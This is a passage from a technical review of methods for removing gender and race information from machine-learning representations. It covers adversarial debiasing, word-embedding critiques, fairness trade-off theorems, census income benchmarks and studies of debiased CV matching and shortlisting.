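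Error rates can also differ between groups when nothing leaks. Elazar and Goldberg offer a proof that on balanced data a representation without leakage guarantees equality of odds, but the proof has a mistake. Suppose a model trained on such data classifies 90% of one group's tweets correctly and 60% of the other's, with the same accuracy on happy and sad tweets. It then labels half of each group's tweets as happy, so its output contains no information about the group, but its error rates are 10% for one group and 40% for the other.

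### Information that is present but not used

A model can contain information about race or gender without using it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that this makes both the adversary's accuracy and the attacker's accuracy unreliable tests.

An invented example with four equally common kinds of people illustrates the argument. Each person has a number for the task, whose sign gives the correct answer, and a number for gender, which is +1 or −1. One encoder passes on only the task number, while the other passes on the task number plus half the gender number.

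| Correct answer | Task number | Gender number | Clean encoder | Mixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, hard case | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Yes, easy case | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No, hard case | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| No, easy case | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1.5 |

If the adversary can only guess gender from the sign of the encoder's output, it is right in the two hard cases and wrong in the two easy ones, so its accuracy is 50% with either encoder. But the mixed encoder is better for the main task because it raises the margin, the smallest distance between any person and the dividing line at zero, from 0.5 to 1. Training that favours a large margin will therefore produce the encoder that uses gender, and the adversary's accuracy will not reveal it.

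Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the task label and the protected attribute are correlated in a certain way among the hardest cases. Their proof covers linear adversaries and an encoder that is fixed apart from a final linear layer.

In this example, a more flexible attacker could learn that 0.5 goes with one gender and 2 with the other, and so identify everyone's gender even from the clean encoder. Its success would show that the encoder's output is correlated with gender, but not that the encoder had used the gender number.

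To measure how much a model uses the attribute, Kumar and colleagues test it on cases whose combination of task label and attribute is rare in the training data. If most happy tweets in training come from one group, a model that relies on group membership will do badly on happy tweets from the other. They compare the model's accuracy on these rare cases, A, with the accuracy, A*, of a model trained on data from a single group, which could not learn to rely on group membership. Their score is |1 − A/A*|, so if A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

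They tested adversarial training on versions of both tweet collections, using RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the encoder. The score was not significantly lower than after ordinary training. On a task comparing two sentences, adversarial training reduced the model's reliance on negation words such as "never", but far from completely. When they started with a model that did not rely on negation words, adversarial training made it rely on them.

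Kumar and colleagues reject part of Elazar and Goldberg's reasoning but reach an even less favourable conclusion about the method. The disagreement over the attacker test depends on what one wants to guarantee. A successful attack proves failure if the aim is to publish representations from which nobody can infer race. If the aim is to keep race out of one model's decisions, the attack is a warning to examine those decisions more closely.

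Complete removal is still rare. In September 2026, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reported tests of several removal methods on five tables of records about people or communities and on two tasks with chest X-rays. None removed the demographic information entirely. On the tables, the best results left attackers with a 52% to 58% chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where guessing gives 50%. On the X-rays, even the strongest setting of the method the researchers relied on only lowered that chance from 98% to 62% and 64%.

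### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

For word embeddings, the best-known criticism comes from Gonen and Goldberg. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which subtracts the gender direction, and gender-neutral GloVe, which trains new vectors so that most of the gender information is in one entry that users can drop. After excluding words on the methods' own lists of gendered words, they took the 500 words originally furthest toward "he" and the 500 furthest toward "she". They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters without giving it any gender labels.

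In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong original gender lean and used it to predict the lean of 4,000 others. In a third, they measured the correlation between a word's original position on the gender direction and the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male.

| Test | Before subtraction | After subtraction | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
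|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing leaves most similarities between words as they were. For word vectors of length 1, the gender direction g contributes (w · g)(w′ · g) to the similarity between words w and w′. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the average occupation had a cosine of 0.08 with g. For two such words, the contribution is only 0.0064, so removing it barely changes their similarity. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

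This matters because a program that learns to treat "receptionist" in a certain way will probably treat its neighbour "nurse" similarly, even though neither vector has any component along g.

However, these tests detect gender that is part of a word's meaning as well as stereotypes. The words furthest toward "she" included "mums" and "breastfeeding", which the lists of gendered words had missed. Any embedding that represents their meaning will place them near other words about women. The tests are strong evidence that gender information remains, but they do not distinguish stereotypes from meaning.

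### Would adversarial training do better?

Gonen and Goldberg did not test Zhang and colleagues' method, but they expected similar results because it relies on the same gender direction.

As calculated earlier, a linear classifier can predict gender as well after the published transformation as before it. We can't predict how k-means would sort the transformed vectors from the learned vector w alone, because clusters depend on distances. But the transformation, like subtracting g, changes a vector along only one direction, so words that are similar in every other respect remain close together, which makes Gonen and Goldberg's expectation reasonable.

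Kenna objected that adversarial training need not be so limited and tested the version that changes the word vectors themselves. Kenna first trained vectors of 300 numbers each on Kafka's novella *Metamorphosis* for 750 passes, then continued for another 750 with an adversary that predicted each word's position on the gender direction from its vector. For comparison, Kenna subtracted the gender direction from the vectors in the usual way.

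| Vectors | Clusters that match gender | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Gender direction subtracted | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Adversarially trained | 66% | 0.431 |

The results after subtraction resemble Gonen and Goldberg's, which suggests that the tests still work on a small scale. The adversarial version did much better, although its 66% is still above the 50% that would indicate no relation to gender. Kenna also tried other settings, and all of them did better than subtraction.

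A plausible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' model learns a single vector w, whereas Kenna's training could change every number in every word vector, 393,600 in all. Kenna's training could therefore move "nurse" away from "receptionist", which no change along a single direction can do if the two words differ in other ways.

But the experiment is very small. The novella yielded only 1,312 words that occur at least twice, compared with the 26,189 in Gonen and Goldberg's main test. Kenna clustered the 200 words furthest in each direction, together almost a third of the vocabulary, so many of them probably leaned only weakly toward either gender. The gender direction came from a single pair, "he" and "she". Because the story is about one man and his family, that direction may reflect the characters as much as gender in general.

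The adversarially trained vectors also had twice as much training as the others in the comparison, so some of the change might have occurred without the adversary. Kenna did not report whether the vectors still represented meaning well. Vectors of random noise would do even better on both tests, because their clusters and neighbours would be unrelated to gender.

Kenna also did not repeat Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test, which is the most like an attacker of their tests. K-means finds the main division among the vectors. Even if that division is no longer gender, a classifier trained to predict gender might still succeed.

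Kenna called for a full-scale test, but nobody seems to have published one. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports the nearest large experiment, which used GloVe vectors for 322,636 words. Their network splits each vector into a part for gender and a part for the rest of the meaning, and gradient reversal makes it harder to compute the first part from the second. For gender-neutral words, they then generate a version of the vector with the opposite gender and take the midpoint between the two.

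SemBias tests which of several word pairs a set of vectors treats as most like "he" and "she". With the basic version of Shin and colleagues' method, the chosen pair differed in gender by definition 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the original vectors. But the test uses the difference between "he" and "she", the same measure of bias that Gonen and Goldberg criticized. Gender-neutral GloVe scored 97.7% in Shin and colleagues' comparison, yet Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still recover gender from its vectors with 96.5% accuracy.

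## Does removing group information make decisions fairer?

Whether decisions would be fairer if an encoder removed all information about group membership depends on the definition of fairness. Removing only part of the information can make decisions less fair, and attackers can usually still recover some of it after adversarial training.

### What a clean representation guarantees

Let R be a representation that is independent of the protected attribute Z, and let a predictor make its decision from R alone. Call S the set of representations for which it predicts a high income. Then

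Suppose a classifier predicts Ŷ = 1 exactly when a person's representation R falls in some set S. If R contains no information about the person's group Z, both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(R ∈ S | Z = 0) = P(R ∈ S | Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

The middle step holds because R has the same distribution in both groups, so any set S contains the same share of each. The result is demographic parity. Since S can be any set, demographic parity holds for every predictor later built on R, including those for tasks the encoder's designers never considered.

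The guarantee no longer holds if the predictor uses anything besides R, such as a customer's first name. It also applies only to the population in which R is independent of Z. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee parity for every possible population, except a useless one that gives everybody the same numbers. If an encoder gives different numbers to different records, there could be a population in which men mostly have one kind of record and women the other. A representation cleaned on the Adult data therefore doesn't guarantee parity among a company's job applicants.

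When R is only nearly independent of Z, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the parity gap, like the one Edwards and Storkey proved. Partial removal lowers this limit, but not necessarily the actual gap. For example, if training lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.3, a predictor's gap could still rise from 0.1 to 0.3. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) likewise warns that the benefits depend critically on how completely the procedure removes associations with the attribute.

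The proof does not extend to equality of odds, which requires R to be independent of Z within each income bracket. R can have the same distribution among men and women overall but different distributions among high-earning men and high-earning women. Conversely, a representation that is independent of sex within each bracket may still reveal a person's sex, because it may reveal income, and most high earners in Adult are men. So when base rates differ, guaranteeing equal error rates and removing all information about sex are different goals.

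Elazar and Goldberg argued that on their tweets a representation without leakage satisfies both criteria. Their argument starts from parity and splits each group's rate of positive predictions by true label. Half of each group's tweets had each label, so with true positive rate t and false positive rate f, parity means that

½t₀ + ½f₀ = ½t₁ + ½f₁.

The halves cancel, leaving t₀ + f₀ = t₁ + f₁. This step needs balanced data. With Adult's base rates, the equation would instead be

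0.30t₀ + 0.70f₀ = 0.11t₁ + 0.89f₁,

which equal error rates satisfy only if the predictions are uninformative. Balanced data make parity and equality of odds compatible, but they don't make one follow from the other. The mistake in the proof, mentioned earlier, is to conclude from the equal sums that t₀ = t₁ and f₀ = f₁.

### The cost of equal outputs

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower limit on the errors of any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Let b be a group's base rate, q the share of the group predicted to have a high income, and e its error rate. If 30% of men are high earners and a model predicts a high income for only 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of men. In general, e ≥ |b − q|. Under parity, q is the same for both groups, so

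e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − q| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in their base rates. This holds for every method, with or without an adversary.

In the test records that Zhang and colleagues used, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners. Under parity, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.1 percentage points, so at least one must be 9.5% or more. A model given everyone's income could reach the 19.1-point minimum by classifying every woman correctly and selecting only 10.9% of men, all high earners.

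The effect on overall accuracy depends on which group has the errors. Women make up a third of the records, so a model that satisfied parity would make the fewest errors by wrongly predicting a high income for about 1,035 women, or 6.4% of all the people tested. Its accuracy could therefore be at most 93.6%, even if everyone's income were known.

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model was wrong about 7.1% of women and 17.4% of men. These error rates add up to 24.5 points, which is already above the 19.1-point minimum for exact parity, so the bound doesn't show that this model would have to become less accurate to reach parity. For approximate parity, the minimum is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. The adversarially trained model had a parity gap of 10.0 points, so its error rates had to add up to at least 9.1 points, and they added up to 28.6.

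An "error" here means a prediction that differs from the recorded label. If women earn less partly because of discrimination, a model with equal outputs for men and women might better reflect what women would earn in a fairer labour market. It would still predict their actual earnings less accurately, and which of the two matters depends on what the prediction is for.

Zhao and Gordon also ran an experiment on Adult, using a predictor with three hidden layers and an adversary that read the last one. They increased the adversary's weight in steps and measured the results on 15,060 test records, where the base rates differ by 19.7 points.

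| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | Difference between group error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed more than four-fifths of the parity gap and added less than one point to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points. Zhao and Gordon consider the results consistent with their theory, but their bound does not explain why the errors increased, since the sum of the errors was above the bound of 19.7 points from the start.

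The difference between the two groups' error rates hardly changed. A second theorem in the paper limits this difference to the sum of three quantities:

- the errors that even the best possible rule for each group would make, added over the two groups;
- the distance between the groups' representations;
- how much the best rules for the two groups disagree.

An adversary targets only the distance, and Zhao and Gordon attribute the remaining difference to the other two quantities. In this experiment, the adversary made the predictions much less dependent on sex, but the model was still about 11 points less accurate for one sex than for the other.

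### When partial removal increases bias

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found a case where debiasing word embeddings made decisions less fair. They tested the subtraction method from earlier work led by Bolukbasi. Their data were 397,340 web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They trained a neural network to predict the occupation from the words' GloVe vectors, which they kept fixed.

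The study compared ordinary vectors with three alternatives. The first deleted explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "she" from the text. The second, standard debiasing, removed the gender direction from neutral words but kept it in gendered ones. The third, strong debiasing, removed it from every word. Both kinds of debiasing also equalized pairs such as "he" and "she" so that the two words differed only along the gender direction. Strong debiasing therefore gave the words in each pair identical vectors.

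The table gives the gap in true positive rate between women and men, averaged over the 28 occupations, and the accuracy of an attacker trained to predict gender from the network's final hidden layer. An attacker that always guessed the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Input | Occupation accuracy | True positive gap (points) | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
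| Ordinary vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap by 31%, while strong debiasing reduced it by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Prost and colleagues' explanation is that neutral words had been masking the gendered ones. They averaged the gender components of all the words in each biography. The averages for men and women overlapped widely, because about 95% of the words are neutral and their components vary for reasons unrelated to the person's gender. When they included only the gendered words, the two groups separated clearly. Standard debiasing removes the noise from the neutral words and leaves the signal from words like "she", which the network can associate with particular occupations.

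This is plausible but probably incomplete. The attacker was already 86% accurate with ordinary vectors, and standard debiasing raised this by only two points, which seems too little to explain such a large increase in the gap. Equalizing may also have contributed, since it makes the difference between "he" and "she" resemble the difference between other gendered pairs. Prost and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across training runs, and they tuned the network only for the ordinary vectors.

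They also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Equalizing the pairs without subtracting the gender direction reduced the gap to 8.0 points. Subtracting the direction from every word without equalizing increased the gap to 10.3 points. They suggest that subtraction alone does not properly handle explicitly gendered words. "He" and "she" can still differ in other directions, so a network can tell them apart.

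Zhang and colleagues' learned transformation also changes vectors along only one direction, so anyone who uses the debiased embeddings for other tasks should check whether they make the results less fair.

### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Researchers often judge debiasing by a score computed from the word vectors alone. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each word w, it computes

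s(w) = (average cosine with male words) − (average cosine with female words).

It then takes the difference between the average s for two sets of words, such as career words and family words, and divides it by the standard deviation of s.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in programs that use the embeddings. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. With each embedding, they trained a program to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They checked whether the program's performance gap between groups rose and fell with WEAT.

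WEAT scores tracked bias in the application only in some conditions. In the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words. For English hate speech, they had no overall relationship. WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall (the true positive rate) was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing. They did not test methods that subtract the gender direction, because they expected these to improve WEAT scores without changing bias in the application.

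Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the score and the application had measured different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun test is about occupations such as physician and secretary. They took new word lists from the applications' data and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. In the pronoun task, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new lists, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard ones. For hate speech, the correlations remained weak even with the new lists, between −0.23 and 0.33.

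A likely reason is that the pronoun test depends on the association between an occupation and a gender, which the matched score measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the associations of its individual words. Even in the pronoun task, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A well-matched score can help rank embeddings for a particular task, but a score of zero doesn't show that the application is unbiased.

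Newer work on large language models has found stronger correlations. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained a male pronoun instead of a female one. It measured this once using the model's next-word probabilities and again after giving the model the task as a written instruction. The correlation between the two measurements across occupations was at least 0.94 for every model. But both used the same sentences and the same kind of score, so close agreement is less surprising than it would be between an embedding score and a separate application. The paper makes no claim about causes.

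Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They trained three language models to assign equal probability to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then trained each model to predict income from records in the Adult dataset, written out as text.

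| Model | Gap between the two answers, before and after | Parity gap on Adult, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 56.0, 5.9 | 30.8, 30.3 |
| Gemma | 61.4, 9.2 | 31.3, 30.3 |
| Phi | 41.8, 2.9 | 34.2, 33.1 |

The gap between the answers, measured in percentage points, shrank by at least 85% in each model, but the parity gap on Adult fell by only about one point or less. The largest difference in error rates fell more, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. On a set of German credit records, Llama's parity gap more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Across all the datasets, fairness improved more often than chance would explain, but Arzaghi and colleagues say they have not established a direct relationship between the two kinds of bias. The small effect on Adult is understandable, because the text of each record stated the person's sex and the models learned from data in which men are more often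 high earners.

### Using sex to equalize results

A model that is allowed to use a person's sex can correct for differences between the groups. The debiased model in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem did this by giving group membership a negative weight.

Supporters of such a correction think that using the protected attribute can make decisions fairer. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) aims for decisions that protected attributes do not affect, but says that the attribute is often useful for removing bias. On this view, a model that is not allowed to use sex cannot cancel its influence through other features.

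Opponents regard the same correction as unequal treatment. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes a conflict between group fairness, which gives groups equal outcomes, and individual fairness, which treats similar people alike regardless of group. Elazar and Goldberg call a classification fair if it does not condition on the protected attribute. The debiased toy model violates that definition even though its output contains no information about the group. It would also fail the French courts' test for discrimination, because changing only a person's group changes the model's prediction.

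Much of the disagreement is about what makes two people similar. For example, women might score 10 points lower than men on average on an aptitude test. If the test understates women's ability by 10 points, adding 10 points to their scores treats equally able people alike, and a rule that ignores sex does not. If the test is accurate, the same adjustment favours less able women over more able men. The scores are the same in both cases, so the data alone cannot show which rule is fair. Training with an adversary for parity will produce this kind of correction in either case.

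The toy problem is of the second kind, because the hidden quantity that determines the outcome really is higher in group 1. The negative weight therefore does not correct a faulty measurement. Anyone who defends the weight has to argue that the difference between the groups should not count, for instance because it results from past injustice.

Moving the correction into an encoder does not avoid the dispute. In the toy problem, an organization could publish u − r, each person's position relative to their own group, and keep the group secret. A bank using these numbers would learn nothing from them about anyone's group. But the organization would need to know each person's group to compute them, and two people from different groups with the same measurement would still get different numbers.

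Zhang and colleagues' income model also received each person's sex as an input. The adversary raised the share of women predicted to be high earners from 32% to 54% of the share of men, which is still well short of the 80% threshold the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the model's weights, so it's unclear how much of the change came from treating men and women differently when their records were otherwise identical. Someone with access to the model could find out by changing only the recorded sex in each test record and counting how many predictions change.

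## Do the results carry over to real CVs and newer text embeddings?

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their income model on people who had answered the same 1994 survey. This test cannot show whether the adversary would work as well in another year or region, or with a different definition of high income. The Adult records also contain no free text, so they offer no evidence about software that reads CVs.

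### The $50,000 threshold

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data from the original survey files, which give exact incomes, and varied the threshold for a "high" income from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, and applied three fairness methods. None used an adversary, but one, LFR, was the clustering approach that Edwards and Storkey had compared with their own.

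Reaching demographic parity or equality of opportunity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than at one near $50,000, probably because so few people earned over $50,000 in 1994. A lower threshold allows a larger difference in base rates, and more predictions have to change. Zhang and colleagues lost only 1.5 points of accuracy with their adversary, but they might have lost more if the Adult dataset had used a lower threshold.

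The threshold also explains why Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model was more accurate for women than for men, because few women earned over $50,000. Ding and colleagues point out that this is unusual, as models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

### Other states and other years

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. The income task, ACSIncome, has 1,664,500 records for 2018. It keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold, which 37% of people in the data exceed. The tasks cover every state and year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on one state or year and test it on another.

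The same method had very different effects in different states. LFR reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. A second method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group after training, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When Ding and colleagues used this method to equalize predictions for racial groups in one state and then tested the model in other states, the gap often returned. But models that satisfied parity in 2014 still satisfied it on records from 2015 to 2018, although their accuracy fell slightly.

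A larger, more recent dataset did not close the gaps either. In the rebuilt 1994 data, the true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. In the 2018 data, which had more than thirty times as many records, the difference was 14.8 points.

An adversary learns from the same kind of training sample as these methods do, so there is no obvious reason why its results would carry over better.

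### Adversaries on the replacement data

Several later benchmarks included adversarial methods. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, including Adult and the five replacement tasks. On Adult, an ordinary neural network's predictions had a parity gap between the sexes of 16.7 points and a gap in true positive rates of 7.9 points. On a sample of 195,665 records from ACSIncome, these gaps were 9.1 and 1.8 points. The 1.8-point gap is close to the 1.1 points that Zhang and colleagues' model had after adversarial training. An adversary therefore has much less to correct on the newer income data, at least for sex.

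They then compared methods across the datasets. With most methods, giving fairness more weight reliably made the results fairer. When the adversary received the predictions, accuracy and fairness varied without a clear pattern, and changing the weight had no reliable effect. The adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, which gives the adversary the representation and also trains a decoder, had the most stable fairness results of any method tested. On criminal records, however, Wadsworth and colleagues had found that an adversary was more stable when it received the predictions than when it received the representation, so the adversary's position alone probably doesn't determine how stable training is.

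These results do not directly test Zhang and colleagues' update rule. Han, Chi and colleagues used gradient reversal for their adversaries, without the projection that Celis and Keswani found important. They also pooled results from many datasets, which makes it hard to tell how well the adversary worked on income alone.

In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) compared their own method, which adjusts a model's decisions after training, with an adversary that took a network's last hidden layer as input. On ACSIncome and other data, methods applied during training, including the adversary, sometimes kept more accuracy but in most cases could not make the groups' results as equal as their method did. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the conflict between the predictor's and adversary's objectives, which makes training unstable. The same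 thing happened when they trained BERT to predict occupations from 393,423 web biographies, so it is not limited to tabular data.

A recent design gives more favourable results. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) added an adversary to a model that learns from many artificial tables. The model can then make predictions for a new table from a few labelled examples, without further training. For each artificial table, their program picks a random column as the protected attribute. The adversary tries to predict that column, and gradient reversal connects it to the rest of the model. After training, a bank could mark sex as the protected attribute in its example records and get fairer predictions for new customers without stating their sex.

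Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from the replacement data, combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The fairness measures improved by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of the same type, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. The model had never seen census data in training, so this is good evidence that an adversary's effect can carry over to new tables. But the figures are averages over all the tasks. Han, Chi and colleagues found parity gaps of about two points or less for both sex and race in three of the five problems, even without any fairness method, so the averages must depend mostly on the other tasks. They also don't show how much the adversary helped with sex and income.

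### Dutch CVs and the pay of recommended jobs

In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) applied adversarial training to real CVs from a Dutch recruitment company. Their study combined the two topics of Zhang and colleagues' paper, word embeddings and income, and unlike the census tasks, it involved people looking for work.

The researchers had 904,576 usable CVs and 12 million job vacancies. The company had removed names, addresses, dates and employers' names from the CVs, and the researchers inferred each person's gender from their first name, leaving out ambiguous names. They trained 300-dimensional word embeddings on the vacancies and represented each CV and vacancy as the average of its word vectors.

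The debiasing method followed Edwards and Storkey, but without the decoder. The predictor estimated which of 21 industries a person had expressed interest in, and the adversary predicted the person's gender. The researchers trained the system five times and averaged the results.

For comparison, they also replaced a short list of gendered words with neutral ones, such as "they" for "he" and "she", and retrained the embeddings. This may not have been a strong baseline, because the list had only six English and five Dutch pairs, and one of the Dutch words, *zijn*, means both "his" and "to be".

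To see how this would affect job seekers, Rus and colleagues matched each of 10,000 CVs to the nearest of 23,501 vacancies with a stated salary. They then compared the hourly pay of the jobs matched to women and to men.

| Representation | Women, mean | Men, mean | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25.28 | €26.09 | €0.81 | €0.22 |
| Gendered words replaced | €25.19 | €26.14 | €0.95 | €0.67 |
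| Adversarially trained | €27.06 | €27.15 | €0.09 | €0.33 |

With the original vectors, the mean gap was equivalent to €1,680 a year. Adversarial training reduced it to €180, although the system received no pay information during training. Rus and colleagues argue that the method therefore does more than remove bias "cosmetically", a reference to Gonen and Goldberg's criticism. They also stress that average pay rose for both sexes, so the gap did not narrow at men's expense.

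### How far the pay result goes

The remaining gap of €0.09 is not statistically significant, but the test leaves considerable uncertainty. From the published standard deviations and group sizes, the standard error of the difference is about

√(10.14²/4,827 + 9.94²/5,173) ≈ €0.20.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about €0.30 in women's favour to €0.48 in men's, and the upper end is more than half of the original gap. The medians are just as uncertain, so the increase in their gap from €0.22 to €0.33 is not good evidence that the adversary widened the gap. The medians do suggest that the typical job seeker saw little change, and that most of the original difference in means came from a minority of well-paid jobs.

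Gender also remained easy to predict after adversarial training. Given the vectors of one man and one woman, a classifier could tell which was which 82% of the time, compared with 94% for the original vectors and 50% for guessing. The classifier's accuracy on single CVs fell only from 86% to 82%. Always guessing "man" would be right 52% of the time, so the training removed about an eighth of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Rus and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new classifier for this test. If the figures come from the adversary used in training, a new classifier might predict gender more accurately, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

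If the adversary made the gender signal smaller without removing it, as the published weights imply for Zhang and colleagues' word experiment, the pay gap could shrink while gender stayed predictable. The recommendations would then be more equal, because the matching depends on distances between vectors. However, another program trained on the same vectors could still learn to treat men and women differently.

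A more serious doubt is whether the recommendations were still useful. A program that picked vacancies at random would have no pay gap on average but would be useless. Rus and colleagues had no data on which jobs suited which people, so they used the accuracy of the industry predictions as a substitute. It fell only from 90% to 89%, which they take as a sign that the new vectors keep the relevant information.

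That accuracy is weak evidence of good performance, because job seekers had named only 2.3 of the 21 industries on average. If accuracy means the share of correct yes-or-no answers, a classifier that always answered "no" would also reach 89%. The true positive rate is more informative, and it fell from 37% to 21%. For legal jobs it fell from 45% to 9%, and for customer service from 12% to 1%. Rus and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations probably suffered too.

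The pay figures are consistent with vaguer matches. Before adversarial training, the average pay of the jobs matched to women ranged from €21.69 in production to €29.90 in policy and executive work. Afterwards, the range across industries narrowed to €24.39 to €30.66, with most of the increase in low-paying industries. One would expect this if people's CVs led less reliably to jobs in their own field. It could also mean that the program had stopped steering people toward poorly paid jobs. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on whether the matches were suitable.

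Some industries also had larger gaps than the small overall one. In financial services, men still got jobs paying €1.87 an hour more than women did. In automation and internet jobs, the gap went from €0.24 in men's favour to €1.50 in women's. The gap narrowed in 16 of the 21 industries and widened in the other five.

Whether the overall salary gap or the gap within each industry matters more depends on the purpose. The data had 3.7 women for every man in administrative and secretarial work, but only one woman for every 11 men in technology. A recommender that followed these preferences could recommend equally paid jobs to men and women within each industry and still have an overall gap. Closing the overall gap is similar to demographic parity, while closing the gap within each industry resembles equality of odds in that both compare only people who are alike in a relevant respect. Rus and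 colleagues say that men and women in the same industry should ideally have similar salaries, but their main result is the overall gap.

### Synthetic CVs with a known bias

With real CVs, nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved a job. FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 artificial CVs, avoids this problem. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset combines real web biographies with generated details such as education, experience and languages. Each profile has a score that ignores gender, calculated with a formula based on recruitment experts' weights, and a second version that is biased against women. Researchers can train a model on the biased scores, as an employer with a biased hiring history would, and then compare its predictions with the fair scores.

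Peña and colleagues did this with text representations from BERT and RoBERTa. In these models, unlike in the embeddings from the early experiments, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. The researchers averaged the vectors over each biography, and a small network combined the average with the other details to predict the score. They used the predictions to shortlist 500 people, then counted how many of the 500 people with the highest fair scores, half of whom were women, were on the shortlist.

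They compared two remedies. The first estimated how much each word contributed to the predicted score, then masked people's names and the influential words that seemed related to gender, such as "husband". The second attached an adversary to a hidden layer of the scoring network. The table gives the results with BERT.

| Training | Women on shortlist | Best women found | Best men found |
|---|---|---|---|
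| Fair scores | 51.4% | 79.6% | 76.8% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 54.8% | 87.6% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Biased scores, adversary | 45.8% | 79.6% | 86.4% |

Masking words produced the more balanced shortlist, but the adversary found more of the best candidates of both sexes. It found as many of the best women as the model trained on fair scores, and more of the best men. Peña and colleagues were surprised by the result for men and suggest that, without gender information, the network gave more weight to qualifications. This would explain an improvement over the biased model, but not why the adversary also beat the model trained on fair scores. Their tables don't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may have contributed. The pattern was similar with RoBERTa.

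### Nine embeddings, with and without gendered words

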